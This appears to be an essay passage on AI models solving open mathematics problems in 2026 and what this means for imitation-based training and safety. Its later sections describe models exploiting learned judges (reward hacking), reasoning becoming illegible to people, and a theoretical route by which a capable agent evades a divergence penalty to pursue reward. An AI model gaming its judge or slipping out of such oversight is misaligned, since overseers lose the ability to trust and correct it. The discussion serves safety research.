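ChatGPT took 17 minutes to replace the bound of 2ᵏ with one that grows like k², which is the best possible. In effect, Nathanson had built his sets from powers of 2, whose sums are all different. ChatGPT used Sidon sets, a well-known kind of set with the same property and much smaller numbers. Gowers says the swap is obvious only after someone has reformulated Nathanson's argument, and he couldn't tell whether ChatGPT had done that.

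He then asked about sums of more than two numbers. Isaac Rajagopal, a student at MIT, had already solved a large part of that problem, but with numbers that grow exponentially with k. He used chains such as 1, 4, 16, 64 because they produce a controlled number of coincidences, like 4 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 16 + 0 + 0 + 0. ChatGPT kept such coincidences without using chains. It started with numbers that have almost no coincidences among their sums, and included 4u for each number u. The multiples then come in separate pairs, and the numbers stay far smaller.

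Gowers reported that ChatGPT spent about 40 minutes on the mathematics and 80 on writing it up, and that he contributed no mathematics himself. Rajagopal judged the result almost certainly correct. He thought the main idea was completely original and said he would have been very proud to find it after a week or two. Gowers compared the result to a perfectly reasonable chapter of a PhD thesis in combinatorics, but added that it relied heavily on Rajagopal's paper. That is an ordinary finished paper by a student, so in this case a record of results was enough to build on.

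OpenAI then announced solutions to ten problems whose main result had seen no progress for at least a decade. Mowshowitz quotes the company's estimate, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000. Willison (2026) took that to mean up to $2,000 for each problem, and noted that OpenAI hadn't mentioned how many problems it had spent the same amount on and failed to solve. One of the ten concerns how large a network must be before every colouring of its links with k colours contains a triangle in a single colour. Gowers had not necessarily expected to see it solved in his lifetime.

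In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (August 2026), Gowers called the results extraordinarily impressive. But he argued that if models were better than people at every part of mathematics, they would already have produced far more of them, given their speed.

Less than eight weeks later, on 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. It claimed full solutions to 63% of the problems and special cases of another 27%. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42%. Each result took about three hours of ordinary computing on average. Leech and colleagues would put at least three of the results at the level of a Fields Medal.

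One of the three concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. The relevant zeros all lie in a vertical strip between 0 and 1, and if the Riemann hypothesis is true, they are all on the centre line, at 1/2. Before October nobody could exclude zeros from more than a narrowing sliver at the edges of the strip. The model proved that there are none beyond 7/8 and, by symmetry, none below 1/8, which rules out a quarter of the strip. OpenAI said it had not found this result by its standard procedure, so the proof probably took far more than three hours.

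On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had found a proof of the hypothesis itself. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, independent mathematicians had run it through several proof-checking programs by the next day and found every step valid.

Gowers's prediction of a plateau was therefore wrong. The 2026 models were trained on mostly the same kind of papers as the models he was writing about, so their success also counts against the stronger claim that nobody can produce a research mathematician from the existing record. It is unclear how much of that success came from practice, more computing power or better data, because the companies changed all three.

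### Whether models have a nose

In August Gowers had one remaining doubt. He suspected that models lacked a sense of which directions were fruitful, partly because they typically see only "tidied up proofs that hide the thought processes of their discoverers". His own sessions with ChatGPT 5.6 Pro supported this. It often proposed approaches that looked much less promising once he had thought them through. It would also report that it had reduced his question to a narrower one, which he found encouraging until it had happened five times with no obvious progress.

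Gowers acknowledges the objection that human mathematicians don't get to read about one another's dead ends either. They develop good instincts anyway, and he thinks much of that comes from "doing rather than emulating". Reinforcement learning also consists of doing. If people develop these instincts through practice, a model that has made millions of attempts ought to be able to as well, and the literature's omission of dead ends isn't much of an obstacle.

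His point that a fast system gains little from learning what to skip is stronger, though it depends on the length of the proof. Suppose that each step offers ten options. A system a thousand times as fast as a person can search only three steps further in the same time, because each extra step multiplies the work by ten. In a twelve-step proof, a person who can rule out seven of the ten options at a glance has about 530,000 routes to consider, while a system without that judgement has a trillion. This judgement therefore helps a great deal on long proofs. On short ones, a fast machine can manage without it, and a reward for the final answer doesn't teach the machine to avoid wasted search. Gowers suggests penalising a model during training for exploring too many dead ends, or for taking the answer from the literature.

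The pattern he was trying to explain has since faded. In August nearly all the most famous AI results were examples or counterexamples, which suit a system that tries many things until it gets lucky. But djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a count posted on the forum LessWrong in December, found that AI was not especially strong at counterexamples. Among the 300 open problems that papers mention most, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. Leech and colleagues found almost the same fraction for the October release, 78 of 372. The biggest result of the year, the Riemann hypothesis, is a theorem, not a counterexample.

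The count doesn't settle the question about nose, though, because Gowers thought models were good at problems that reward wide knowledge and many attempts, not at counterexamples as such, and proving many theorems also rewards those things. OpenAI's model solved or partly solved about 9% of the 4,000 problems it tried. It may have found the 9% with short enough routes, or the other 91% may still be hard for anyone.

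To pass his cap-set test, a model would need a method completely different from anything he had thought of trying, followed by a flurry of activity as people work out what the method can do. The October zeta-function result was a shock, but more because of what it proved than how it was proved. Leech and colleagues quote one verdict of "nothing much" on its originality, and the paper on the result describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible. Another October result, which settled whether any algorithm can tell if an equation has a solution in fractions, seems closer to passing the test. People had been stuck because they couldn't define the whole numbers within the fractions by a certain kind of formula, and the model's proof doesn't need such a definition.

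*The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) suggests that the proof may be mathematics' equivalent of Move 37, which AlphaGo played against Lee. Terence Tao had said in March that a proof would surely need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. But Williams reports that the proof is so long and rough that nobody can yet tell whether it contains new ideas. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician and a leading advocate of Lean, as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

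It is also unclear whether the nose was Alpöge's or Claude's. In a letter quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz 2026), Alpöge writes that he started the two of them on combining two quite different ideas from a simplified setting, and guided Claude to the right analogue. Choosing a path like that is more or less what Gowers means by nose. But by Alpöge's account, Claude far outpaced him near the end. One existing proof of a simpler version of the hypothesis depends on something like a repeated root, which ordinary whole numbers don't seem to have. Claude proposed imitating it with a chain of standard constructions called theta lifts. For a sum over the numbers up to X, the chain would have √X links, which Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians.

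### How much of it came from experts' text

The mathematician Roman Sauer has a favourite trick: replacing a smooth space with a measurable object from ergodic theory, the study of long-run averages, where nobody expects it. In October he found this trick, along with two papers built on it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he considered as far apart as problems can be. Sauer called the solutions deeply creative and said he was stunned (Proofs and Prompts, *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions*, 2026).

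A specialist's published trick evidently contributed a lot to those two solutions. The model learned it from finished papers, or from later papers that used it, and then worked out for itself where else to apply it. This fits the view that a model can learn techniques from published results and learn how to use them through practice. If that is usually true, the best researchers' papers matter a good deal and their missing notebooks much less.

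One example can't show how often this happens, and nobody outside the companies can check, because they don't publish the mixture of text their models train on. Anthropic published a summary for Claude Opus 5, but that is a model the company sells, and Alpöge worked with an internal one. A developer could have trained heavily on the writing of the thousand best mathematicians, or paid some of them to write out their reasoning, without anyone outside knowing. The success of the 2026 models therefore doesn't show whether text from elite researchers contributed almost nothing or was essential.

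The record of how the models reached their results is mostly private too. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the October results, along with what Leech and colleagues call a compressed summary of the attempts at those ten. Claude (2026), an August paper on the zeros of the zeta function with the model as its author, has an appendix of about three pages on how the model found the result. Wiles wrote only a little more about how he found his, but a complete log of Claude's work could exist, and a company could train the next model on it.

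Gowers would like to test models that are less powerful than the newest ones and have had limited access to the literature, to see what sort of problems they can still solve. He says this is hard to learn from the best models, partly because an idea in their output that seems to come from deep thought may have come from someone else's paper.

### Where checking is slow

Yudkowsky wrote after the Riemann proof that the methods behind it should "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". Mathematics is close to the ideal case, because Lean can check a proof regardless of who or what wrote it. Sixteen attempts at each of 4,000 problems would need 64,000 checks. The laboratory behind the Haverford study carried out nearly 4,000 reactions in a decade, so 64,000 reactions would take it about 160 years at that rate.

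A developer can use another AI model as the judge instead, but such judges are easy to fool. DeepSeek scored R1-Zero with simple rules because its researchers had found that a model trained to score well with a learned judge tends to exploit the judge's mistakes. Training against judges as lenient as the models Ho and colleagues tested would mostly teach a model to write persuasive research proposals.

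There was little direct evidence from such fields in 2026, and most of it is discouraging. The models that did no better than always answering 50% on Igoe and colleagues' biology forecasts were already good at mathematics, so what they had learned there didn't carry over. But the task tests forecasting from evidence, not the ability to do research, so a model could do badly on it and still design useful experiments.

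Gong and colleagues got an improvement from practice on research decisions, where no program can check the answer. But they rewarded similarity to what researchers had done, so their check relied on a process record.

Even in mathematics, Lean can check whether an observation is correct but not whether it is interesting. Gowers noted in May that combinatorics starts from questions, whereas people in other areas start from a circle of ideas, see where it leads, and need some way to tell interesting observations from dull ones. Williams raises the broader possibility that the ability to prove the Riemann hypothesis doesn't extend far beyond abstract subjects like mathematics and programming. Models could then prove the hardest theorems and still struggle to plan a wedding, though he has no evidence either way.

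### What practice does to the imitation

If practice does fill the gap in the record, the result may be an excellent researcher, but it is no longer an imitator of anyone. In a 2025 exchange, Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, argued that pure imitation makes a system much less capable. Cole Wyeth, who studies the mathematical theory of intelligent agents, answered that better imitation could include learning the way humans do.

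Wiles illustrates both points. A perfect copy of the Wiles of 1986 would not have known Flach's method, which he took up in 1991. To finish the proof, the copy would have had to change as he did, through years of trying things and reading new work. Byrnes is right about a copy that can't do this, but Wyeth's reply describes one that can. Building that copy from data would require a record of somebody changing over time, and almost nobody has left one. The developers of 2026 instead let the model practise against a checker, which gives it no reason to learn the way a person would.

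The experiments already described show this drift away from human behavior. AlphaGo Zero played better than the network trained on human games but was worse at predicting human moves, and R1-Zero's reasoning became hard for people to follow while its answers improved. Cohen and Hutter's case for the safety of imitation depends on training that makes a system harder to tell apart from people. Training by reward didn't push either system to resemble people, so although the argument doesn't show that such systems are dangerous, it gives no reason to think them safe.

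The leading chatbots still have some protection, because their training penalises them for straying from an imitator's behaviour. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell argue that this protection fails when the system is capable enough. The penalty is measured in bits, and an agent that always writes a token to which the imitator gives a 1 in 8 chance incurs a penalty of 3 bits. If the developer tolerates 20 bits per conversation, the agent can cause one event to which the imitator gives a chance of about one in a million.

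An imitator with no record of its demonstrator in some situation has to spread its probability over many possible behaviours, and simple ones get a fair share. One simple behaviour is to do whatever earns the reward. If the imitator gives that a one-in-a-million chance, the agent can bring about an unfamiliar situation and start doing it, which adds about 20 bits of divergence from the imitator. Once the new behaviour is in the conversation, the imitator predicts more of it, so continuing adds almost no further divergence.

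Cohen and his co-authors prove a version of this for an ideal imitator that considers every explanation a computer could run. The penalty for switching to bad behaviour depends on how long it takes to describe the new situation and the reward, and it doesn't grow with the length of the bad behaviour. They thought the systems of the time were too weak to show the failure exactly as the theory describes it, but when they fine-tuned a language model with such a penalty, they found evidence that the problem is plausibly relevant in practice. Real language models are far from ideal, so the theorem is more a warning about stronger systems than a description of current ones. But it bears on research more than on most uses, because an unsolved problem is a situation in which nobody has shown what to do.

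Their remedy is to replace "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". It relies on the kind of cautious imitator that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda described in 2022, which asks the demonstrator what to do when its best explanations of the demonstrator disagree. Because the imitator asks when it is uncertain, the agent can't exploit that uncertainty. But someone has to be there to answer, and the questions would come most often when the work was newest. Claude's chain of √X theta lifts left Alpöge in awe, and a system limited to what Alpöge might have done would presumably have stopped there and asked him.
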